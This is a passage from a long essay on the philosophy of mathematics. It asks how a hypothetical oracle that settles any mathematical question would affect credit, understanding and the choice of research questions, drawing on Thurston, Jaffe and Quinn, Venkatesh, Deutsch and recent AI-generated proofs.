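This is only one man's recollection, written some twenty years later, and nobody seems to have asked the people who left. Thurston was also defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget that his essay was a reply to Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticised his later work. His account also doesn't separate the two causes, since the papers were hard to read at the same time as the credit was running out. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) offers another reading, in which mathematicians choose problems where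 they can be sure of a "contact of minds" with an audience. Thurston says that most of them don't like to be lonely. A student might have avoided foliations because few people were left to talk to.

The case doesn't transfer directly to the oracle, because Thurston's theorems had proofs. Students had to master difficult papers before they could add anything, whereas a verdict takes a second to read. Thurston also got the credit for proving the theorems, whereas that credit would still be unclaimed after a verdict from the oracle. In both respects the oracle would leave newcomers better off than Thurston did. But Thurston drove people out of only one field, and they could look for open questions in another, while the oracle would settle the questions in every field at once.

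### How Thurston changed his practice

Thurston worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary space near each point, as the earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. He conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure, a claim now called the geometrization conjecture. Two or three years later he proved it for a large class of them, the Haken manifolds.

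This time he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. Every couple of months he sent out notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, but their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980 he found that some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while other parts were the reverse. Some parts would have taken an hour with anybody, because nobody yet had the background.

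Thurston was also deliberately slow to state or publish proofs of all the theorems he could prove, which left room for others to earn credit. Other mathematicians found further proofs of his theorem for Haken manifolds, which led to new concepts and more mathematics. By 1994 quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject. In 2003 Grigori Perelman completed a proof of the full conjecture by a very different method. Thurston had thought it unlikely that anyone would prove it by extending his proof for Haken manifolds.

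He could hold theorems back because only he had them. PYTHIAGORA answers anybody who asks, so its users could leave one another such room only by agreeing not to ask, and one impatient person could break the agreement. But his readers most lacked his way of thinking, and the oracle's answers would still leave that for people to work out.

Jaffe and Quinn describe the same episode quite differently. They write that Thurston gave beautiful but insufficient hints and never fully published the proof, and that for many investigators the claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Armand Borel, who disliked much of their article, also thought the lack of solid foundations had probably harmed Thurston's programme. Thurston replied that he had published the substantive parts of the proof and received almost no response to them. If both accounts are fair, his new practice attracted people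 to the subject but discouraged some who wanted to work on the theorem.

### Jaffe and Quinn on claims without proofs

Jaffe and Quinn worried about what they called "theoretical mathematics", meaning conjectures and intuitive arguments without proofs. They thought it was valuable when labelled honestly and didn't want to suppress it, but they thought it did damage when mathematicians presented it as established and took the credit.

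The damage Jaffe and Quinn describe resembles what pessimists expect from the oracle. When somebody claims a theorem without giving a full proof, others find it hard to justify the work of supplying one. Colleagues will see that work as "filling in the details of a theorem by X", whereas they would give credit for the same work if X had offered only a conjecture. People therefore keep away, leaving what Jaffe and Quinn call a dead area. They say that somebody usually fills the gap much later, with methods from a different topic where nobody disputed the credit.

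One of their examples involved Jaffe himself. In 1973 the mathematicians Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced that they had established the existence of phase transitions, abrupt changes like the freezing of water, in a type of quantum field theory. The announcement interrupted the work of James Glimm, Jaffe and Thomas Spencer, who had been trying to prove the same result. They resumed about two years later, when no proof had appeared, and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

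They presumably stopped because they expected somebody else's proof to appear, and the oracle wouldn't give anyone that expectation. It would also solve two other problems on Jaffe and Quinn's list. Jaffe and Quinn fear that people who speculate without proofs go astray because nothing corrects them, and that later researchers can't tell which parts of a speculative work are reliable. The oracle would correct the speculators and show later researchers which claims are reliable, but it would do nothing about the problem of credit.

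As a remedy, Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors call an unproved claim a conjecture and that a major share of the credit be reserved for the person who proves it. Mathematicians already treated famous conjectures such as Fermat's Last Theorem this way. If they treated the oracle's verdicts the same way, a statement with a "yes" verdict would be like a conjecture known to be true, and the first person to prove it would get the credit.

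### Replies to Jaffe and Quinn

Several mathematicians and physicists doubted that there was a problem. Benoit Mandelbrot, the pioneer of fractals, called the worry that provers would lose their credit "an empty fear". He said that he had always presented his ideas to mathematicians as conjectures, and that brilliant people had promptly taken them up and received full credit for their proofs. But Jaffe and Quinn recommended this same practice, so his experience supports their remedy as much as it counts against their worry.

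Atiyah told a story that is a better counterexample. W. V. D. Hodge, who developed an influential theory relating the shape of a space to certain equations on it, published a faulty proof because he didn't know enough analysis. Better analysts later supplied correct proofs, but Hodge kept most of the credit. Atiyah told the story to show that insight can deserve more credit than rigour, but it also shows that people sometimes fill in the details of someone else's theorem even though that person keeps most of the credit.

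The physicist Daniel Friedan thought the existing rewards were sufficient. In his experience, people get substantial credit for a rigorous treatment of somebody else's idea if it shows that the idea is wrong, if the proof is especially difficult, or if the proof contains original and fruitful ideas. Routine proofs earn little credit, and he saw no reason to change that. The oracle would remove the credit for showing that an idea is wrong, since anyone could find that out by asking. Difficult proofs and fruitful ideas could still earn credit, and these are the proofs that matter most to Rav's argument. Schwarz likewise rejected any fixed share of credit for a rigorous proof, because the proof may be a hundred times harder than the informal argument or may need only a careful student.

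In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn agreed with Thurston that mathematics is teamwork and that people who speculate must share the credit. But they noticed that few of those who replied had been troubled by the problem themselves. They wrote that exceptionally powerful mathematicians can judge new work and discard the errors, while everyone else depends on the published literature, which is also where people find techniques for other problems. An oracle would free average mathematicians from having to trust experts about what is true. But if the experts then stopped writing proofs, average mathematicians would be worse off, because they would have fewer techniques to learn from.

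### Bessis on the theorem economy

Bessis once deterred other mathematicians from proving a theorem by announcing it himself. He calls it his best theorem, but he never wrote it up. The proof came to him while he was preparing his last invited conference talk, and he added the result as an informal remark at the bottom of the final slide. He hoped that a young mathematician would find it and work out the details, but he later decided that this hope was foolish because his claim had "killed the incentive" for anybody else to do the work.

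His explanation is that mathematicians create value mainly by introducing concepts but earn their living from theorems. For example, he considers two definitions in an unpublished preprint his most innovative work, but he permanently raised his standing with a different paper, in which he used one of them to solve a well-known conjecture. He argues that this did little harm for a long time, because theorems are so hard for people to prove that anyone who solved a big conjecture had almost certainly had a new idea. Theorems were therefore evidence of new ideas, and they were much easier to judge than the ideas themselves.

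Machines that prove theorems break this connection, and Bessis fears that the rewards will go to the machines, leaving people with none for making sense of the results. An oracle would break it more completely, because a correct answer to an open question would no longer be evidence that anyone had an idea.

Some of Bessis's readers disagreed. A mathematics professor commented that colleagues, including some very good ones, didn't seem to rank people by theorems and cared more about what each person brought to the community. Bessis answered that many mathematicians do value teaching and exposition but still defer to theorem-proving in some situations, especially hiring, and that there are hardly any large prizes or prestigious careers for anything else. A computer scientist pointed out that people can build on a statement they don't understand and return to it when they need to know why it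 is true. This is a fair objection to the idea that a settled question stays closed for ever, although it may stay closed for a long time.

Another commenter unintentionally supported him. This mathematician had abandoned several projects on learning that the answers were probably somewhere in the literature. A natural question about groups generated by reflections remained unresolved because the existing papers were too hard to follow, and the commenter wasn't willing to spend a couple of weeks on a result that probably couldn't be published. The likelihood that somebody had already settled a question was enough to stop the work. The commenter was still interested, and would gladly have had an AI system find the answer and then shared it with everyone, but saw too little reward for the effort.

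These are anecdotes, like Thurston's, and people who kept working without credit, as Hodge's successors did, may have had less reason to write about it. But the anecdotes come from different decades and fields, and in each one somebody lost interest in doing the work while still thinking it was worth doing.

### Whether to blame the oracle or the rewards

Mathematicians left foliations, and nobody wrote up Bessis's theorem, under the ordinary rules for credit. Those rules can therefore harm understanding without an oracle. The oracle would spread the harm throughout mathematics, because it would settle every precise open question as soon as somebody asked it.

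How much harm followed would depend on what mathematicians then gave credit for:

| What earns credit | Who could earn it once everybody has the oracle |
|---|---|
| Settling whether a statement is true | Nobody, since anyone can ask |
| Producing the first proof | Whoever first extracts one from the oracle |
| Finding a proof with original and fruitful ideas | People who go on looking for such proofs |
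| Giving others a way of thinking that they can use | People who explain |

Jaffe and Quinn's remedy, credit for the first proof, would work if people used the oracle only to learn whether a statement is true. But a user can also extract a formal proof from PYTHIAGORA with about one question per bit, and a computer could ask the questions. Credit would then go to whoever could query the oracle fastest, even though the proof might teach nobody anything. Friedan's standard, which gives credit for original ideas, would work better.

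Thurston wanted to go further and reward a much broader range of work. He compared mathematics to soccer, where one or two players score the goals but nobody concludes that the others wasted their efforts. Even if one person could prove every theorem in a subject, he wrote, the theorems would be wasted if nobody else learned them. The oracle would be in much the same position. One of Bessis's readers proposed that master's and doctoral students get credit towards their degrees for explaining theorems that AI systems have proved. Universities could do the same for theorems that an oracle had confirmed.

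Explanations are harder to reward than theorems because they are harder to judge. Bessis, who wants the rules to change, concedes that the old ones reduced arbitrariness and helped mathematicians guard against nepotism. A hiring committee can check whether a candidate has proved a theorem, but experts may disagree about whether an explanation is good. Thurston also noticed that people credited with proving an important theorem gain confidence and attention, and often become much more productive. A new system would have to do the same for people who explain things.

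The oracle could help judge explanations. If understanding consists partly in abilities, as Avigad holds, a good explanation should let readers predict the answers to related questions. A committee could give an explanation to some readers, ask them a hundred such questions without letting them consult the oracle, and then use the oracle to mark their answers. The test would miss much of what mathematicians value, such as whether an idea leads to a new theory, and authors might start writing for the test. But it would come closer to measuring understanding than counting theorems does.

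Better rewards would not replace everything that people get from looking for proofs. One of Bessis's readers objected that mathematicians want to discover things as well as understand them, and some of them work for the chance to be the first person to know that a statement is true. The oracle would take that chance away whatever the profession chose to reward, though mathematicians could still be the first to know why a statement is true.

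## Who chooses the questions

Mathematicians would still have to decide which theorems to explain and what to ask the oracle, which answers only the questions people put to it. Pessimists therefore also worry that, even if universities gave full credit for explanations, people who stopped understanding new mathematics might run out of questions worth asking.

### Why random questions don't help

A computer could keep generating random questions for the oracle, but almost all true statements are uninteresting. Adding "and 271,828 + 314,159 = 585,987" to any theorem worth knowing gives a longer statement that is also true but no more interesting. Other pairs of numbers below a million give about a trillion such statements for every theorem, each only about twenty symbols longer than the original.

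The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares open problems to the ocean around a country that is short of drinking water. Anyone can produce an open problem at will, for instance by asking for the digit of π in position 10^(10^10). But most are unlikely to reveal anything about other questions, or are too easy or too hard to learn from attempting. PYTHIAGORA could identify that digit of π in at most four questions, but knowing the digit would still be worthless.

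In the same thread, Tao writes that AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas, so mathematicians can no longer find promising new problems there. The oracle would flatten it everywhere, since every yes/no question would take one query. The length of a problem's shortest proof would be the only rough guide left to its difficulty.

### What makes a question worth asking

The axioms don't determine which questions to ask either. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh quotes a 1937 example from Edward Huntington, a Harvard professor who studied systems of axioms. The system starts with only "and" and "not". Somebody then introduces "a or b" as an abbreviation for "a and b are not both false". Once anyone asks what "a and (b or c)" equals, the axioms force the answer "(a and b) or (a and c)". But "there is nothing in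 the postulates which requires us to ask the question", Huntington wrote, and nothing in them explains why anyone gave "or" a name. He attributed both the question and the name to human volition.

Huntington's remark isn't enough to prove the pessimists' case. It shows that questions come from people, but people want to know things for many reasons. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will vibrate, for example, doesn't need to understand any recent theorem.

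Weatherall and Wolfson connect questions and understanding more closely. They hold that a theorem has epistemic value only if it is interesting, meaning that mathematicians learn something from it that matters to their goals and values. A theorem can fail this test because it is trivial or because it concerns structures that have little to do with the rest of mathematics. They mention the old joke that every whole number is interesting, because the smallest uninteresting one would be interesting for that reason. They reject a similar defence of dull proofs, on the grounds that the goal was never to produce strings of correct sentences.

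If they are right, what counts as interesting depends on what people already understand and what they hope to understand next. People whose understanding had stopped growing could work on their existing questions for a long time if answers came slowly, but the oracle would answer them all in an afternoon.

The oracle could help somewhat in finding new questions. Users can't ask it whether a statement is interesting, but they can ask whether there is a provable statement of fewer than fifty symbols that, used as an extra lemma, would halve the length of the shortest proofs of a hundred given theorems. If the answer is yes, they can work out the statement by asking about one symbol at a time, and it would probably be worth knowing.

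But the shortest version of something isn't always one that people can use. A group, for example, is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Textbooks define it with several axioms. William McCune used a program called OTTER to prove that a single one is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

Venkatesh says he could never use this definition in his course. He thinks mathematicians' concepts are adapted specifically to human minds. Number theorists often replace every number by its remainder on division by a prime, partly because division and other familiar school algebra still work. DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved a competition problem about two unknown numbers a and b by taking remainders on division by ab + 1, which usually isn't a prime. Venkatesh solved the same problem using one prime at a time.

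### Concepts that nobody would build

One of Venkatesh's experiences supports the pessimists. In the appendix to one of his papers, he and his co-author set up an elaborate system of concepts to determine whether a single number was positive or negative, which is the sort of question PYTHIAGORA answers. He likes the system, but he says they wouldn't have developed it if a machine could have told them the sign.

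New concepts let people ask new questions, and without the right concepts people can miss a good question for a long time. Venkatesh's example is a method for finding the eigenvalues of a matrix. A matrix is a table of numbers that describes a way of transforming space, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. The method writes the matrix as a product Q × R of two simpler matrices, multiplies them in the opposite order, R × Q, and repeats this with the result. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the diagonal numbers change from 2 and 2 to 2.8 and 1.2, then to about 2.98 and 1.02, approaching the eigenvalues 3 and 1.

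Pure mathematicians already knew the factorisation in another form, but their description of it gave them no reason to swap the factors, and other people discovered the method. An oracle would have confirmed that the method works if anyone had thought to ask.

Venkatesh thinks people will still make concepts, because they will need them to talk to one another and perhaps to machines. But he thinks mathematicians may rewrite their language so thoroughly that those of today and those of the near future could hardly understand each other. That would change which questions people ask, but wouldn't necessarily reduce their number.

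### An oracle for experiments

Physics has a similar thought experiment. In the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, David Deutsch (1997) imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. He uses it to argue against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions. If instrumentalists were right, people with this oracle would have no further use for theories, except as entertainment.

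Deutsch argues that scientists would first have to know which experiments to ask the oracle about. If engineers described a spaceship and a test flight, the oracle might predict an explosion on take-off, but it couldn't tell them how to prevent it. To improve the design, they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. In research, the oracle would replace laboratories and particle accelerators, but scientists would still have to come up with theories to test. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out without explaining it.

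Choosing an experiment takes a skill of its own. Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* that their intuition for setting up a new experiment still "feels like witchcraft" to him.

Deutsch makes a similar argument about the number of theories. The theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold is testable, but nobody has tested it, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. There are infinitely many theories like it, so although the oracle would make each test easy, people would still need explanations to decide which theories to test.

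Only part of this applies to mathematics. An experiment tests a theory in one case, and a theory that passes may fail in the next. The nearest mathematical equivalent of Deutsch's oracle is a calculator that checks Goldbach's conjecture for one even number at a time, whereas PYTHIAGORA settles it for all of them. PYTHIAGORA would therefore replace the laboratory and also do the part of a theorist's work that involves finding out whether a general claim is true.

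Deutsch's point about design is weaker in mathematics too. PYTHIAGORA's users can extract a proof or a counterexample without understanding it. Even Deutsch's engineers might get a working spaceship they don't understand if they let a computer vary the design and ask the oracle about each version, much as evolution produced wings. This could take an enormous number of questions.

Deutsch (2016) argues that no prediction can be strictly without explanation, because a testable theory must at least explain which outside factors would spoil the test. Mathematical statements have no such factors, so someone can copy one correctly from a book, type it into the oracle, and get a verdict while understanding almost nothing.

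But in both science and mathematics, somebody has to want the answer. Scientists and engineers get many of their questions from outside their theories, such as when a rocket explodes or a patient falls ill. Some mathematical problems also come from applications, as Rav acknowledged in a passage that Weatherall and Wolfson quote, and people would keep asking those even if their understanding of pure mathematics declined. Pure mathematicians take most of their questions from earlier mathematics, so they might run out of questions if that happened.

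### A library of every proof

In his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (February 2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, imagines a library, created by superintelligent AI systems, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians could read any volume but never write a new one. He thinks they would be "unbelievably excited" and get to work immediately. He says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that his job wouldn't change at all, because it already consists of trying to understand things.

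Litt's title refers to a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library of every possible book, most of them gibberish. In Litt's library, every volume is a correct proof, but nearly all of them prove something dull. Readers would have to choose what to look for, just as PYTHIAGORA's users must choose what to ask. A patient user of the oracle could also extract a version of any volume that is short enough to read.

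If a mathematician's job is to understand, a question stays open until somebody understands the answer, even if the oracle has already given it. Proofs also lead mathematicians to new questions, such as why a condition is necessary or whether the same method works elsewhere. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly calls theorems and proofs only the residue of mathematical work, whose product is human understanding.

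De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess. Chess has fixed rules and one starting position, so a perfect player would settle who wins. Mathematicians, however, can always define a new object and ask about it. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, expects the frontiers of mathematics to keep expanding, because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to their difficulty. With an oracle, only the infinite supply of problems would remain as a reason, and it isn't enough by itself, because most of those problems are like the distant digit of π.

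Litt's readers are also trained mathematicians who arrive at the library with plenty of questions. A stock of good questions can last for decades. Paul Erdős died in 1996, and Quanta Magazine reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to three more of the problems he posed. But Erdős chose his problems after a lifetime of proving theorems. Litt's optimism therefore seems right for people who keep reading and digesting proofs, but doubtful for people who only look up which theorems are true.

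### From a proof to a definition to new conjectures

Both sides can test their claims against an episode in number theory that can start from formulas like n² + n + 41. The formula n² + n + q equals q² when n = q − 1, so at best it gives primes for every n from 0 to q − 2. It does so when q is 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 or 41. Does any larger q work?

In 1912 Georg Rabinowitsch showed that this is a version of a problem that goes back to Gauss. In modern terms, the problem is to find which number systems built from the square root of a negative whole number allow only one way of factoring into primes. Gauss knew of nine such systems and believed there were no others. The last of them uses √−163, and 163 = 4 × 41 − 1.

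Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, solved the problem in 1952. As Venkatesh explains, he used a set of functions from an old algebra textbook by Heinrich Weber, where most modern authors would use a single, more elegant function. Weber's functions are redundant, but they satisfy extra equations. By comparing two of these, Heegner turned each number system he still had to consider into a pair of whole numbers A and B with

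(B − 2A²)² = 2A(A³ + 1).

This equation has only six solutions. One is A = 2 and B = 14, which makes both sides 36. All six belong to number systems that Gauss already knew, so there are no other such systems, and 41 is the largest q.

Mathematicians disregarded Heegner's proof until after his death, because he was an outsider and relied on a book by Weber that contained imprecise statements and whose explicit style had gone out of fashion. People discovered that the proof was essentially valid only after Alan Baker and Harold Stark found other proofs in the 1960s. Heegner had turned special numbers such as √−163 into solutions of an equation. Bryan Birch developed this idea into a general way of finding solutions, now called Heegner points, for many other equations. In the early 1980s he and Nelson Stephens calculated many of these points and conjectured a formula for how complicated they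 are. Benedict Gross and Don Zagier proved such a formula, which completed Dorian Goldfeld's argument about the whole family of problems that includes Gauss's.

A verdict could have broken this chain at the beginning. If Heegner had asked whether 41 is the largest q and had read "true", he might never have worked out the equation for A and B, and nobody could have got the idea of Heegner points from the word "true". Extracting the shortest formal proof might not have helped either, because it need not have resembled Heegner's. Baker's proof, for example, uses quite different methods. But Heegner also used Weber's functions in the same paper to solve other equations, so he had a second reason to study them.

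An oracle's verdict would have done less harm fifteen years after Heegner published his proof in 1952. Mathematicians took the proof seriously only after other proofs had settled the theorem, and his idea still led to a new definition and new conjectures. This is evidence against the pessimists. The oracle could even have saved most of those fifteen years, because readers in 1952 could have asked it about the doubtful steps that Heegner took from Weber and found out within minutes which were true. But they might not have bothered to read a schoolteacher's difficult proof of a theorem the oracle had already confirmed.

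A person had to come up with the definition of a Heegner point, because the term is not the answer to any yes/no question. As with Huntington's "or", nothing in the axioms shows why anyone would name it. A mathematician who knew only the yes-or-no answer to Gauss's problem could not have asked how complicated Heegner points are, or noticed that the question was missing.

Once Birch and Stephens had the points, the oracle would have been as useful to them as Deutsch's is to physicists. They would still have needed calculated examples to think of a formula, but they could have learned at once whether each guess was always true. Mathematicians could then have used Goldfeld's argument without waiting for Gross and Zagier, who might or might not have spent years finding out why the formula is true.

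## What mathematicians did with results whose proofs explain little

Since 1976, mathematicians have used computers to produce opaque proofs, which people can check but learn little from. Because nobody has an oracle to experiment with, mathematicians' response to these proofs is the closest available test of Rav's forecast that people stop looking for reasons once they have an answer.

### The four-colour theorem

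In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. According to *The Death of Proof* (Horgan, 1993), a computer spent about 1,000 hours on some 2,000 cases that would have taken far too long by hand.

The plan of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take such a map with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken listed clusters of countries, at least one of which must appear in this map. They used a computer to show that, for each cluster, one could shrink it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original. This contradicts the assumption that the map needs five.

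The list comes from assigning a number, called a charge, to each country on a map. The map covers a globe, exactly three countries meet at every corner, and a country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k. Euler's formula implies that the charges always add up to 12. For example, the six faces of a cube have four neighbours each, so their charges add up to 6 × 2 = 12, and the twelve faces of a dodecahedron have five each, so theirs add up to 12 × 1 = 12. Since the total is positive, some country must have fewer than six neighbours. Appel and Haken then moved charge between countries according to several hundred rules and worked out which clusters could still have a positive charge afterwards.

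A reader can understand all this and still not know why four colours are enough, because the proof gives no common reason why the 2,000 clusters pass the computer's test.

Mathematicians kept working on the four-colour theorem after it was proved. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used it to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the four-colour problem from maps to networks in general. In 1997 they and Daniel Sanders published a simpler proof of the theorem, with 633 clusters and 32 rules for moving charge, though it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. Gonthier had to find a new way of describing maps to do this, and he later wrote that formalising a proof forces people to understand why it works. Moving charge around, a technique older than the proof, also became a standard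 tool for other colouring problems.

Thurston thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. The geometer Pierre Deligne similarly told Horgan that he believes in a proof "if I understand it, if it's clear", but he also worried that a computer's mistakes are hard to find. Robertson and his colleagues wanted a new proof partly because nobody seemed to have checked the old one completely, including the parts done by hand. They had tried to read it themselves and given up. An oracle that confirmed the theorem would have removed that reason for seeking a new proof.

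An oracle's verdict of "true" would also have given mathematicians less to work with. They had known the general plan long before 1976, but not whether a list of manageable length existed. Appel and Haken produced one, which Robertson's team could then set out to shorten. The verdict alone would have left open whether the plan could succeed, unless somebody had also asked the oracle that.

### Why 7,825?

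In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 in the 1980s, and he paid them the prize. The question was whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. There are 2^7,825 ways to colour the longer list, a number with 2,356 digits. They cut this down to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

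We can see roughly what goes wrong at 7,825. Its square is a sum of two squares in seven ways, including 625² + 7,800² and 5,180² + 5,865². If 625 and 7,800 are both red, and 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, then 7,825 can't be either colour. The computer established that every successful colouring of the smaller numbers leads to a clash of this kind. But that doesn't explain why a clash first becomes unavoidable at 7,825. The square of 325 is also a sum of two squares in seven ways, yet the numbers up to 325 can be coloured successfully.

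Other computer scientists later confirmed the result with a checking program they had proved correct. Heule applied the same technique to further problems. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem in Ramsey theory in April 2026 by combining this kind of search with code written by language models. Ramsey theory studies patterns that no colouring can avoid.

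Nobody seems to have explained why the number is 7,825, however, and few people seem to have tried. Mathematicians may suspect that there is no reason short enough for a person to grasp. If they are right, they learned hardly more from the 200-terabyte proof than they would have from an oracle's "no", and they lost little by moving on.

### A short proof that nobody understands

A proof can be opaque without being long. On 29 January 2000 Stephen Wolfram found, with an automated theorem prover, that every law of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follows from a single equation:

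((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c,

where a · b means "a and b are not both true". Anyone can confirm that the equation holds by trying "true" and "false" for each letter. It is much harder to see why everything else should follow from it, even the simple law that a · b = b · a.

The program's proof has 307 steps and fits on two pages of very small type. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram admitted that nobody, including him, had made much headway in understanding it in a quarter of a century. He counted which intermediate results the program had used most often. One was a · b = b · a, which takes 104 steps to prove, and much of the hard work is done once it is available. He couldn't connect most of the others with anything mathematicians had studied before. He suggested treating the proof as a natural object and looking for regularities in it, and he publicly challenged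 others to understand it.

Credit can't be the main obstacle here, because Wolfram already had the credit for the axiom, plainly wanted to understand it, and had 25 years to do so. He concedes that there may be no human way to understand this proof, though somebody might find a different one that people can follow.

An earlier machine proof in the same area fared better. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski and others had tried to prove it for decades. Two years later Bernd Dahn published a version of the proof reorganised for human readers. Plenty of people had been waiting for an answer to the conjecture, whereas hardly anyone had been waiting for Wolfram's equation.

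### Machine proofs that people could read

In 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open problems, and some of their proofs were clear. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro one of Erdős's problems, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own approach through probability. The model took a different route and proved the result in less than a page. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Jared Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs.

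Within a week of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in the plane, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared on 20 July, and a post by Terence Tao cited in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", is dated the next day. Collas observed that people soon began to ask what they could learn about the conjecture from the counterexample.

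Lesser-known problems have attracted much less attention. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes dozens of AI-generated proofs on websites that collect open problems, including the database of Erdős's problems. He expects many to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for the proof. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

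### Tao and Collas on what remains to be done

Tao's essay is based on his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and explains in stages why he finds it inadequate. Somebody also has to verify the solutions, because people want to know that they are correct. A verified proof that nobody understands is still disappointing, so somebody has to explain it. Other mathematicians then have to digest it, by accepting it and using it in their own work. Finally, the result should enter textbooks as part of the standard theory, with what Tao calls its right proof rather than its first. This last stage is the slowest and, in his view, the most valuable.

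While proofs were scarce, mathematicians had little need to say that a proof must also be verified, explained and worked into a theory, because whoever solved a hard problem usually did some of this along the way. Tao expects AI to separate these stages. Proofs would then accumulate faster than anyone could verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone could write readable accounts of them, and published proofs faster than anyone could work them into a theory.

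AI systems can help with the explaining too. Tao cites a test in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Experts judged the answers of four AI systems for exposition as well as correctness. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

But Tao thinks a proof can be too smoothly written. People tend to leave traces in their proofs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show a reader where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought out Bourgain's papers. This is one exceptional reader's experience, and many others presumably gave up on them. Still, it suggests that a machine could make a proof easier to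 read without making it easier to learn from.

He proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a proof of an open problem has earned in the past.

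Collas also thinks the explaining is the important part, and he argues this in economic terms. If understanding is the product of mathematical work and theorems are only its residue, a machine that makes theorems easier to produce has not made understanding any easier to produce. Responsibility for correctness, he says, is now "the cheap half". Reading a proof, relating it to other work, repairing it and teaching it take years, and nobody pays for that work directly. He reports that AI companies got disappointing results from training their models on published papers and online forums, and had to commission new texts from mathematicians. If that is right, even a company that cared only about theorems would need people who could explain them. But his sources are practitioners he doesn't name, and he was writing in August, before the largest results of the year.

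Gowers shares this concern but is more pessimistic. According to The Decoder, he fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, so that in a decade or two the literature might be enormous, with no community of people who really understand it.

### The autumn of 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the release was nicknamed the "Mathpocalypse" and that mathematicians around the world were still trying to digest the papers in November. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a proof assistant could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and checked that they were consistent, "not that I understood any of them" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

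That remark describes anyone who runs a proof checker without reading the proof. They learn about as much as they would from an oracle, although they can still study the proof later.

Experts did study some of that autumn's proofs closely, including one of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The headline article in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singles out this proof because human experts had worked through it, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

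Researchers were just as quick to simplify and extend the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although it has no practical use. They can't have done this mainly to be certain of the answer, because the original proof came with a version in Lean. Presumably some wanted to see how such a surprising result could be true, and some wanted to publish a good paper quickly. The motive hardly matters for understanding, as long as both lead to clearer proofs.

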